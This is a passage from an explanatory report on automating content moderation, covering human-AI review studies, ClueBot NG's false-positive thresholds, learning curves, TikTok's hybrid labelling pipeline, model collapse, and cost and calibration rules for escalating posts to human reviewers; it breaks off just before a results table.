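Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a human check is least likely to improve accuracy when the program is already more accurate than the reviewers, which is also when a site's operators are most tempted to automate.

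Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, reviews experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

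The second figure is less certain than the first because only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone. The researchers' checks of the agents' work were also small. Results varied widely between experiments, so a site can't predict its own outcome from the average. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes.

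Jain and colleagues did improve accuracy by dividing the work between an AI fact-checker and crowd workers. The AI was right about 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences, well ahead of the workers. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, however, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the workers' majority vote. Leaving those sentences to the workers and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

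They then gave people help with the hard sentences. When people saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, they could weigh the evidence for themselves, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. When they also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much, even though it is often wrong on these sentences.

A similar effect appears in the reporting of illegal posts. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to find illegal posts in a simulated feed and pick the provision of German criminal law that each one broke. Some had no help, some saw a single provision suggested by an AI with a short reason, and others saw arguments for and against several provisions.

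Each person with AI help got correct assistance on one illegal post and deliberately wrong assistance on the other. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. A single correct suggestion made people faster, but single suggestions did not improve the reasons people gave in their reports and sometimes made those reasons worse.

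The study was a stress test with an AI that was wrong half the time, so its results don't predict accuracy with a better AI. It also didn't test the AI alone. Still, any site that keeps reviewers as a safeguard can plant known errors to measure directly how many of the machine's mistakes they catch. If reviewers approve nearly all of the mistakes, the human check adds cost and delay but very little accuracy.

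A site that tests its reviewers in their first week may get a different result a few months later, even if the program hasn't changed. As the raters in the study by Jain and colleagues gained practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer began to do harm.

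## Whether more training data will close the gap

When a program does worse than the reviewers it would replace, its developers can ask for more time and more examples. ClueBot NG's operator did this in November 2010, predicting that the bot's unexplained errors would virtually disappear as its dataset grew. The operator didn't expect the same of its other errors. The operator wrote on Wikipedia that most of the good edits the bot undid were poor in some way and looked a little like vandalism. The bot would always undo some of those, because its operators accepted a certain false positive rate to catch more vandalism.

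The reasoning behind the prediction was sound. ClueBot NG used a neural network, which learns from labelled examples what features tend to accompany vandalism. With few examples, it can mistake a coincidence for a pattern, and it has little basis for classifying an edit unlike any in its training data. During the trial, it restored vandalism by undoing the edit that had removed it. The operator explained that the dataset had few or no examples of such repairs.

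The argument has become stronger since then. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) summarises research which found that a language model's prediction error falls steadily as its training data grows, over many orders of magnitude. It also cites findings that general training on text has the effect of multiplying the examples for a specific task, and that neural networks given enough data can learn the right answers even when wrong labels outnumber correct ones. A program can learn from all of the millions of human decisions that a large platform collects, while a reviewer sees only a small share, so on this view the program will eventually overtake the reviewers.

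Less than two weeks after the prediction, the same operator wrote that false positives "can never be entirely eliminated". The two statements are compatible, because errors can become rarer without disappearing. The benefit of additional data depends on how fast the errors decline and where the decline stops.

### How error falls as examples are added

A learning curve shows how a program's error changes with the number of training examples. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fitted such curves to 11,536 training runs with a common formula:

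error = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of examples, a sets the size of the error that data can remove, b sets how fast that error shrinks, and c is the floor, the error that remains however large n becomes. For an invented program with a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 3 percent, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Error that more data can remove | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 3% | 13% |
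| 1 million | 3.2% | 3% | 6.2% |
| 100 million | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 10 billion | 0.3% | 3% | 3.3% |

The first million examples help a lot. After that, halving the removable part always takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 16 times here. Going from 4 to 3.5 percent would take 1.6 billion examples.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) attributes this slow decline to the large number of rare situations. Suppose a site has 1,000 equally common kinds of post, and a program can learn each kind from one example. Then 5,000 random examples would teach it all but about 0.7 percent of the kinds. But on a real site, a few kinds are common and many are rare, so most new examples are of kinds the program has already learned.

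Rare violations give language models trouble. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested models on texts that often broke several rules at once. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 79 when every label counted equally but 54 when every category counted equally, because it often missed rare categories such as drug abuse.

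Developers can speed up learning by choosing training examples instead of sampling at random, but someone has to find the rare cases first. ClueBot NG's operators chose examples this way when they sent reported false positives to volunteers for labelling.

TikTok has published part of a learning curve from real moderation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, trained a model to recognise sexually suggestive videos, using between 20 and 100 percent of their human-labelled data. They set the threshold so that half of the model's flags were correct. It then caught 55.2 percent of violations with a fifth of the data and 63.0 percent with all of it, and the curve was still rising. (Elsewhere they give 33.2 percent for this measure on the same issue, so the trend is more informative than the level.)

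More labels would therefore still help TikTok, but producing them would take a lot of work. Even if the floor were zero, a power law through those two points implies that halving the missed violations would take about 340 times as much data. The full training set had at least a million videos, and people need 35 seconds or more to label one, so labeling 340 times as many would take over three million hours.

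### Errors that more examples leave in place

Part of the error floor comes from disagreement among reviewers. If seven in ten competent reviewers would remove a comment, a program's decision on that comment can match a randomly chosen reviewer's at most 70 percent of the time. Developers can estimate this limit by having several people label the same items, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends.

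Occasional slips by annotators tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but consistent differences don't. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that labelling errors often follow a pattern, because some items are harder than others and some annotators are less reliable. Annotators' personalities matter too. In one experiment that Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, people prone to putting themselves down labelled significantly more messages as harmful. A clearer rule can settle some disagreements, but not those between people who want different rules.

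Missing context also causes errors that more training data can't remove. Kath and colleagues give the example of "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which can be neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice. A program given only the transcript can't tell which, however many transcripts it was trained on. In a small study of recorded conversations, a system that also analysed the sound was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 86 and 88 percent for the two text-only systems.

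TikTok's system has the same limitation. It receives 16 still frames per video and no audio, so it misses fast movements between frames and violations that are only audible. Chen and colleagues plan to add audio tools and improve how frames are chosen. This part of the floor can shrink a lot with better inputs rather than more training data. Some of ClueBot NG's errors were similar. The bot flagged one good edit apparently because it didn't recognise web colour codes, and the operator expected a better parser to fix that. A critic noted that the bot could have avoided restoring the vandalism by checking the text it was about to put back.

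The formula also assumes that the world stays the same. When a site changes a rule, some old labels become wrong, and training on more of them may only make the program more confident in the old rule. TikTok often updates its labelling guidelines monthly.

New events and new slang have a similar effect. Hate speech classifiers do much worse on text written long before or after their training data, according to studies that *HALTT* (2026) reviews. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Its score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over 52 weeks without retraining, the score fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, while the score of a copy retrained every quarter stayed much steadier. Moderation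 models predict rule violations rather than engagement and may lose accuracy more slowly, but they too benefit more from recent examples than from additional old ones.

People also adapt to the filter. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes a program that detects memorised answers in a language test. Detections jumped with each new version and then declined, apparently because test takers learned that the program had changed and switched to other templates, so the developers had to keep searching for new ones. Spammers and vandals also have an incentive to change tactics once a program catches them, which is one reason training data on their past behaviour becomes less useful.

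### Written rules instead of labelled cases

Language models can apply a rule written in a prompt, so a site no longer needs thousands of labelled cases before it can automate a new rule. If the rule changes, the site can edit the prompt.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained CoPE, a fairly small language model, only to read a policy and a post and answer whether the post breaks the policy. They wanted to keep it from relying on a general sense of what is offensive, so they wrote strict and permissive versions of each policy and trained the model on the same posts under several of them. A post could be a violation under one version and acceptable under another, so the model could be consistently right only by following the policy's text.

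A tool based on GPT-4 produced most of the labels. The developers wrote a policy, had a language model reword it, and used the tool to label posts under both wordings. People reviewed only the posts where the two labels differed. The developers then clarified the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed closely.

CoPE's F1 was 91 for hate speech, 90 for toxic speech, 89 for sexual content and 88 for self-harm, but only 73 for harassment. GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model, scored 87 for hate speech and 30 for harassment. The test labels came from the same process as CoPE's training labels, so the scores partly measure how well CoPE imitates the labelling tool. On an outside hate speech dataset, both models scored 84. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested only English and say their method needs policies clear enough for human readers to agree almost completely (an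 F1 of at least 90 between them). Written policies therefore don't remove the part of the minimum error that comes from disagreement between readers.

An independent test in October 2026, *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), gave mixed results. It covered CoPE, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and other models on four English datasets that define hate speech differently. Conventional classifiers trained on one dataset scored up to 54 points lower on the others. CoPE scored between 64 and 94 and GPT-6 Sol between 68 and 98, and neither was trained on any of the datasets for the test. A site without its own labels is clearly better off with a language model than with a classifier trained elsewhere.

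Giving models the written definition did not reliably improve their agreement with human labels. Paschalides and colleagues compared results with and without each dataset's definition in 28 cases. The definition clearly improved agreement in eight, clearly reduced it in eight, and made no clear difference in the other 12. It changed up to 28 percent of a model's decisions. Even CoPE agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when it had the definition.

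The models may have misapplied the definitions, or the people who labelled the data may not have followed them. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, a site that edits its policy can't assume that the program follows the new version. To test the program, the site needs people to label hundreds or a few thousand posts under the new policy, rather than the millions needed for training.

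A few well-chosen examples can also make up for an unclear rule. On sexually suggestive videos, TikTok's model scored 36.0 when it read the whole guideline and 62.6 when Chen and colleagues split it into 17 smaller rules. Adding 96 past cases raised the score to 74.9. A conventional classifier trained on at least a million labelled videos scored 62.2. But on poor-quality videos, the classifier scored 93.4 and beat every version of the model that didn't use the classifier. The model also used training data, since its developers had first trained it on 920,000 examples about TikTok videos.

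### Whether such systems can only look backward

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue against leaving moderation to a model with a written policy. One of their objections is that the model's developer also gives it instructions, which take priority over the site's, so a site's rule may not have the effect it seems to have.

Neumann and colleagues also object that a community's moderators gradually lose expertise if a model applies the rules for them. Moderators learn how a rule works by applying it and arguing about hard cases, and they use that knowledge when they revise it. Words also change meaning, but the model interprets them by past usage. Neumann and colleagues conclude that "AI can only look backward" and should only assist human moderators.

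Dong and colleagues found some support for the technical objection. They judged the same texts under rules for four settings, including shopping reviews, where the rules forbade all insults, and an esports chat, where they allowed most. GPT-4.1's precision was 72 percent under the shopping rules but 51 percent under the esports rules. The researchers suspect that the model reacted to offensive words even when the rules allowed them. But permissive rules also make violations rarer, which lowers precision even if the model applies the rules equally well.

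A model that can search can read this morning's news, just as a database lookup can confirm a paper too recent for the model to know, so the claim about looking backward is not literally true of it. Whether search improves moderation is less clear. When Dong and colleagues gave the model Kimi K2 web search, its F1 rose by only 3 points, and it became much slower. They conclude that applying the rules was harder than finding facts. However, their test couldn't show much benefit from fresh information because they built it from existing public datasets. A test on posts about the past week's events would be more informative. TikTok might benefit from such a test, but its plan to let its system search the internet has not yet been carried out.

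A site can also let the model look up its own recent decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that needs no training and moderates posts by comparing them with past cases. Its accuracy still depends on whether the case library is correct, broad and up to date.

The objection is strongest where nobody has made the decision yet. Suppose members of a forum start using a harmless phrase to mock one group of users. A model with search might well work out the new meaning from recent posts, perhaps sooner than a moderator would. But it can't look up whether the forum wants to forbid the phrase, because the members haven't decided. It could propose an answer, but treating that proposal as the forum's rule would transfer the decision from the members to the model.

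### Where fresh labels come from

Fresh labels are still useful for testing, for new rules and for new kinds of abuse. At a company like Meta, reviewers' decisions are also used as training data. If the reviewers leave, that supply of labels stops unless the company pays for labelling separately.

On Wikipedia, automation instead attracted volunteers to label training data. A critic suggested that ClueBot NG should stop editing and only record what it would have done until it had enough data. The operator replied that nobody would volunteer to label edits for an inactive bot, whereas its live edits brought in a steady stream of helpers. Live editing let people see the bot's mistakes, which gave them a reason to correct them.

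TikTok shows how a company can reduce human labelling without ending it. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues described a system already in use that labels videos for training the platform's smaller moderation models and for estimating how common violations are. Its labels don't remove videos directly. For simpler issues, it works as follows:

1. The model estimates the probability that a video breaks the guideline.
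2. If the estimate is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, the system accepts the model's label automatically.
3. If the estimate lies between the thresholds, a person also labels the video. The label stands if the two agree.
4. If they disagree, a second person labels the video and the majority wins.

For harder issues, the model replaces one of the two people who would otherwise label each video. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds to give the model as many videos as possible while keeping overall quality at least as high as with people alone. This reduced human labour by 27 percent for sexually suggestive videos, 52 percent for clickbait and 85 percent for inappropriate promotions. They didn't add a second model's vote, because it often gave the same label as the first.

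The model's F1 on sexually suggestive videos was 76.5 overall but ranged from 72.4 to 79.1 across the five largest language groups. Human annotators scored 73.0 overall, slightly above the model's lowest score, but Chen and colleagues don't report human scores by language. In the model's weakest language, it wrongly flagged 13.2 percent of acceptable videos, compared with 8.6 percent overall. A moderation model trained on those labels may learn to be too strict with creators who use that language.

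The test set also had about as many violations as acceptable videos, whereas only about 10 percent of the videos in the human-labelled training data were violations. At that rate, the model's precision would fall from 88 to about 47 percent if the system accepted every label from the model. The overall scores therefore understate how much the human labels in the middle range matter.

Those labels are also unusually useful for training, because they cover cases the model finds hard. But mistakes the model makes with high confidence never reach the middle range. To find them, TikTok has people check a sample of the automatically accepted labels, at the same rate as it checks human labels. It also feeds corrections from successful appeals back into the data. Chen and colleagues call this a collaboration between people and models, and they want a broader audit for bias before the model decides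 more videos alone.

### Training on machine-made data

A company could try to replace the missing human labels with machine-made ones, and this can work. In research that Kath and colleagues review, three language models voted on 48,330 labels for biased news text. Classifiers trained only on these labels performed about as well as those trained on experts' labels, and better than the three language models.

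Language models that label training data have consistent biases, which a larger dataset doesn't average out. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which some models labelled too few posts as abusive, while others, trained to be cautious, labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. A classifier trained on such labels would probably inherit the bias.

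Training on machine-written posts carries an additional risk. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which quality declines and rare content disappears when each generation of a model trains only on text from the previous one. Suppose one post in 1,000 uses a certain dialect, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 posts for its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them uses the dialect, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. This would be a serious loss for moderation, because programs already handle rare cases worst.

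*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) points out that that experiment was an extreme case, because no new human data came in over the generations. In practice, developers usually mix human and machine-made data. The study tested mixtures with up to 50 percent machine-made data and describes harm rising gradually, from modest at around 20 percent to severe at around 50 percent. Other researchers found that keeping the original human data and adding to it helps prevent collapse.

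*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that looks more worrying, a proof that as little as 0.1 percent machine-made data can stop a model from improving further. Such data raises the floor of the learning curve, so more examples no longer help. The proof doesn't show that the model gets worse with every generation, or that every mixture that includes machine-made data has this effect.

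Filtering can make machine-made data much more useful. In some experiments cited in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), models trained on examples that passed a verifier did better than models trained on the full human-written dataset. The benefit depends on the verifier, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) identifies the verifier's bias as one of the main factors.

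A proof checker is close to an ideal filter because it accepts only valid proofs. A developer can generate millions of attempts and keep the correct ones. No such checker exists for hate speech. A model that filters examples of hate speech is predicting what reviewers would say, and if it misreads a dialect as abusive, the filtered data will contain the same mistake. People who know the dialect would still have to label some real posts to reveal it.

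## Choosing which cases the machine decides alone

A program that makes too many mistakes to replace reviewers may still be good enough to handle some of their cases. Most moderation programs score each item, and the site sets a threshold above which the program acts. A higher threshold means fewer wrong removals but more missed violations.

A site can also use two thresholds, as TikTok does when it labels videos. The machine removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up those below the lower one and escalates the rest to a person. The best thresholds depend on how much harm mistakes do, how much reviews cost and how often reviewers are wrong.

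### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a program estimates that a post breaks the rules with probability p. Leaving up a violation does harm worth M dollars, and removing an acceptable post does harm worth W dollars. A review costs r dollars, and h is the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. The site has three options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The machine leaves the post up | pM |
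| The machine removes the post | (1 − p)W |
| A person decides | r + h |

Without a reviewer, the machine should leave or remove the post, whichever has the lower expected cost. The site should therefore let it decide alone if

min(pM, (1 − p)W) < r + h

A site should automate a case when the expected cost of machine error is lower than the cost of human review plus the expected cost of human error.

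In an invented example, a missed violation costs $2 and a wrong removal costs $4. A reviewer who earns $20 an hour and reads 100 posts in that time costs 20 cents per post. The reviewer misjudges 5 percent of posts, whether or not they break the rules. The expected costs are then:

| Probability of a violation | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.04 | $3.92 | $0.40 | Leave up |
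| 30% | $0.60 | $2.80 | $0.37 | Review |
| 70% | $1.40 | $1.20 | $0.33 | Review |
| 97% | $1.94 | $0.12 | $0.30 | Remove |

The two thresholds are 19 and 92 percent, where the costs are equal. If the reviewer misjudged 15 percent of posts instead of 5, the thresholds would move to 35 and 86 percent, and the machine would decide more cases. The relevant error rate is the reviewer's rate on the escalated posts, which are often hard for people too. In the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, the crowd workers did worse on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest.

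The rule also assumes that p is accurate. Suppose only 80 percent of the posts that the program rates 97 percent likely to be violations actually are. Removing them automatically would cost an average of 80 cents each, while a review would cost 32 cents. The site would be automating the wrong cases and couldn't detect the mistake from its own estimates. Escalation therefore depends heavily on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

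Setting the weights also takes judgement, because someone has to decide how many missed threats are as bad as one wrongly deleted post. A company that counts only its own losses may make W, the weight on a wrongful deletion, very small, because the person who wrote the post bears most of the harm. The rule covers only errors and review time. If a site believes it owes people a human decision in some cases, it has to add a penalty for denying them one or keep those cases out of the calculation.

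### How ClueBot NG sets its threshold

ClueBot NG, Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, has a single threshold. It reverts edits that score above it and leaves the rest to human patrollers. Most earlier bots relied on lists of bad words and other simple rules. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, these caught only 5 to 10 percent of vandalism and also reverted quite a few good edits. ClueBot NG learns instead from edits that people have labelled as vandalism or constructive. It handles a new edit in four steps:

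1. A Bayesian classifier looks at each word that the edit adds. It uses counts of how many vandal edits and how many constructive edits in the training data added the same word, and combines them into a probability of vandalism. Words that vandals rarely use lower the probability. Another classifier does the same for two-word phrases.
2. A neural network takes these probabilities, along with many other statistics about the edit, and produces a score between 0 and 1. It can let a rude word pass in an otherwise harmless edit, or catch vandalism made up of words that the classifiers don't know.
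3. The bot compares the score with the threshold.
4. If the score is higher, a few filters can still stop the revert. The bot spares editors on a whitelist and editors with many edits and few warnings. It also doesn't normally revert the same person on the same page twice in a day.

The operators choose a false positive rate, and software finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism without exceeding that rate on a set of human-reviewed edits that the bot wasn't trained on. The rate they choose therefore limits how much vandalism the bot can catch. It caught about 55 percent at a false positive rate of 0.25 percent, and about 40 percent at the later setting of 0.1 percent.

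Because the false positive rate is fixed, a better model catches more vandalism but doesn't spare more good edits unless the operators also lower the rate. They lowered it twice in 2010, first from the original 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent because editors preferred that rate, and then to about 0.1 percent after a long argument on Wikipedia about how many of the bot's reverts were wrong.

An editor called Stepheng3 had started that argument with the estimate that one revert in 28 was wrong, which came from this arithmetic:

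- Assume that 10 percent of edits are malicious and the bot reverts 60 percent of those. Its correct reverts then make up 6 percent of all edits.
- The other 90 percent of edits are good, and the bot reverts 0.25 percent of them. Its wrong reverts make up 0.225 percent of all edits.
- The share of reverts that are wrong is 0.225 / (6 + 0.225), which is 3.6 percent.
- If the bot makes 2,500 reverts a day, about 90 of them are wrong.

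The same calculation works for the two settings on the bot's own page. For 100,000 edits, of which 10,000 are malicious, it gives:

| False positive rate | Vandalism reverted | Vandalism left for people | Good edits reverted | Share of reverts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5,500 | 4,500 | 225 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 6,000 | 90 | 2.2% |

The stricter setting wrongly reverts 135 fewer good edits but leaves another 1,500 acts of vandalism for patrollers to find, or about 11 for each good edit saved. It is the better setting only if a wrong revert does more than about 11 times as much harm as an act of vandalism left to patrollers.

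Stepheng3 thought wrong reverts did great harm because they drove away newcomers. The bot's operator thought it had to catch a large share of vandalism to be worth running. The original ClueBot had caught an estimated 5 percent, so it reverted some vandalism before patrollers did but did not save them much time.

Someone in the debate also argued that wrongly reverting 1 in 400 good edits was acceptable if the bot correctly reverted 200 in 400 vandal edits. Good edits are much more common than vandalism, so there would be more wrong reverts for each correct one than these rates suggest. With nine good edits for every malicious one, the bot would make 9 wrong reverts for every 200 correct ones, or about 1 for every 22.

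The stricter threshold appears to have made the bot's reverts more reliable, since wrong reverts fell by 60 percent and correct ones by only 27 percent, according to the bot's page. A critic, Peter Karlsen, warned that it wouldn't help if it cut both by the same factor. The true share of wrong reverts was probably lower than in the table, which leaves out the effect of the filters. After the change, one user reported checking over 100 reverts to find a single wrong one.

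Karlsen also proposed using the neural network's scores to choose edits for people to review. Patrollers already looked through suspicious edits with a program called Huggle, but its filters were crude. If a person confirmed each revert, the network's threshold could safely be much lower. *Notes on writing a Wikipedia Vandalism detection paper* (2016), by a developer of such tools, recommends the same division of labour. A bot should revert edits on its own at a false positive rate of around 0.1 or 1 percent, and people should review everything else that might be vandalism, so that together they catch at least 95 percent of it.

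For edits that people review, the useful measure is how many they have to read to find a given share of the vandalism. A model that lets patrollers find 95 percent of vandalism by reading a tenth of all edits saves them a lot of work, even if it is far too unreliable to revert edits by itself.

### Finding rare hate speech

If one edit in ten is malicious, even a moderately accurate program can be right in most of its reverts. Hate speech is much rarer. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) audited Twitter (now X) using public tweets from a single day in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets, with three people reading each one. On average across eight languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy. Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online.

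The researchers then tested whether software could have removed the hate by itself, using popular open-source classifiers, Perspective API (a commercial service that scores text for toxicity) and GPT-5.1. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. On a measure that summarises precision across all thresholds, where a perfect classifier would score 1, the best classifier scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. GPT-5.1, which gave only a yes or no for each tweet, caught much of the hate but had very low precision.

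Many of the errors came from tweets that were offensive but didn't attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38 percent of those scored in the top 0.5 percent. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

Because hateful tweets are rare, a program that catches 90 percent of them with 90 percent precision can wrongly flag only about 3 in every 10,000 acceptable tweets. ClueBot NG's stricter setting allows it to wrongly flag 10 in every 10,000 acceptable edits.

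The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent of scores. In a set of 100,000 tweets, the 3,200 highest-scoring would include about 145 hateful ones. If the platform removed all 3,200 automatically, about 95 percent of the removals would be wrong. But a person who read them would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 when reading at random. At 20 cents per reading, each hateful tweet found would cost about $4.40, or about $13 if three people read every tweet.

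Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of triage, in which software decides what people read first. They gave each tweet a priority:

priority = hatefulness score × log(1 + engagement)

Engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes a tweet receives in its first ten minutes. Two thirds of hateful tweets had none, while the top 11 percent received 80 percent of the total. Because most hateful tweets had hardly any audience, reviewers can prevent most of the exposure by catching a minority of them.

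In the simulation, each moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. The researchers assumed a wage of $20 an hour for English and adjusted it for local prices elsewhere. They compared the total with Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

| Languages and readers per tweet | Cost of preventing 80% of engagement with hate | Cost of finding 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| All eight languages, three readers | 7.9% of revenue | 16.6% of revenue |
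| All eight languages, one reader | 2.6% of revenue | 5.5% of revenue |
| English, three readers | 1.3% of revenue | 8.2% of revenue |

With three readers per tweet, preventing 80 percent of the engagement would take about 21,700 moderator positions across the eight languages. At the staffing levels the company reported in 2023, moderators would have prevented 24.5 percent on average in the six languages with figures, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

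Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than because of technical limits. They note that the cost of reviewers for English is far below the maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act, which is 10 percent of global turnover, so a platform could afford them. But hiring them would save the platform money only if regulators were likely to impose large fines, and they acknowledge that enforcement has lagged.

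The simulation also makes human review look better than it would be in practice. It assumes reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read and remove it before anyone else engages with it, and it doesn't count the acceptable tweets they would wrongly remove. The people who labelled the data agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50), so real reviewers would make both kinds of mistake. The costs include wages but not management or training. On the other hand, the simulation uses three readers per tweet, which is more than most platforms use.

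The finding that software can't do the job alone may be out of date. The tweets are from 2022, the researchers chose the open-source classifiers in August 2024 and didn't retrain them, and GPT-5.1 was the newest model they tested. They also told GPT-5.1 to look for "subtle or implicit negativity", which may be broader than the labellers' definition and could have lowered the model's precision. GPT-6 Sol has since agreed well with human labels on some hate speech datasets. But high agreement on a research dataset is weak evidence of a false positive rate as low as 3 in 10,000, because measuring a rate that low takes a very large sample of ordinary posts.

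### Whether low confidence predicts error

Escalation helps only if the machine tends to be unsure when it is wrong. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Six general-purpose language models decided whether to flag each item, and Hu recorded the probability each model gave its answer.

The models differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Hu sorted each model's decisions by confidence and considered what would happen if people reviewed the less confident half. The last column below is calculated from Hu's error rates and would be 50 percent if confidence were unrelated to error.

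| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the half it keeps | Share of its errors that people would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

Low confidence predicted error in every model, but sending uncertain items to people helped the best model most. Even if people handled half the items, OLMo would still be wrong on about a quarter of the rest. Changing the confidence threshold can't fix this, because many of OLMo's mistakes are among its most confident answers.

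All six models were also overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides that by a number T, and converts the result back to a probability. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled items. For Gemma, the best T was about 6, which turns a stated confidence of 99 percent into 68 percent. In the invented example above, the machine should remove a post with a 99 percent probability of breaking the rules but send one at 68 percent to a person.

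Temperature scaling reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It doesn't change how items rank by confidence, so the error rates in the table stay the same. It helps a site apply the cost rule correctly, but it can't make the confidence scores better at separating a model's mistakes from its correct answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini doesn't provide the probabilities behind its answers, so a site that uses it has to ask the model how confident it is. In the six models where Hu could compare the two signals, self-reported confidence was worse than the probabilities at picking out errors. Hu's results also depended on small details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the models' main type of error reversed in 4 of 12 tests, so a site should recalculate its thresholds whenever it changes the prompt.

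Hu also weighed the models' errors at different base rates and found that OLMo does best when harmful content is rare, because it raises few false alarms. If 1 percent of posts are harmful and missed violations and false alarms count equally, OLMo would make about 10 mistakes per 100 posts and Qwen2.5-32B about 18. But a program that never flagged anything would make only one, so a site with few violations should include that option in the comparison.

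These false alarm rates, including GPT-5.4-mini's, are probably higher than they would be on ordinary posts, because some of the benchmarks contain harmless items that look harmful. But GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of harmless items, over 300 times the 3 in 10,000 that automatic removal of hate speech on Twitter would need. It also missed 19.4 percent of harmful items. Specialised moderation models raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items.

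Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, which take rules written in ordinary language but return only a choice, a probability or a score. In several tests, Jev's confidence was useful for choosing which cases people should review, although it wasn't consistently well calibrated. Laya's confidence was less useful. Violations were common in these tests too. For example, 30 percent of the posts in the dataset from the social network Bluesky were unsafe.

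### Learning when to ask a person

A model's confidence in its answer is only one sign that it may be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to combine several signs and predict whether the first model's decision was correct. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the content and a rule, and gives one of four answers: no violation, violation, inconclusive evidence or inconclusive definition.
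2. Software records the probabilities of the likeliest answers, the model's own statement of its confidence, and whether it chose one of the inconclusive answers.
3. The second model, a simple statistical one called ridge regression, turns these signs into a probability that the answer is correct. It learns to do this from cases where the right answer is known.
4. If that probability is below a threshold, a person reviews the case.

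The researchers chose the threshold to minimise cost. They assumed that reviewers make no mistakes, which sets h to zero in the cost rule. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' pay and the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose. By these estimates, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error, so asking a person saves money only when the machine is more than 64 percent likely to be wrong.

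The results for GPT-4o mini, now an old model, show how demanding that is. The test had about 900 decisions on English texts, and the model got 150 of them wrong. The number of errors caught follows from the accuracy scores that Bachar and colleagues report, and the last column counts each review as 0.64 of an error:

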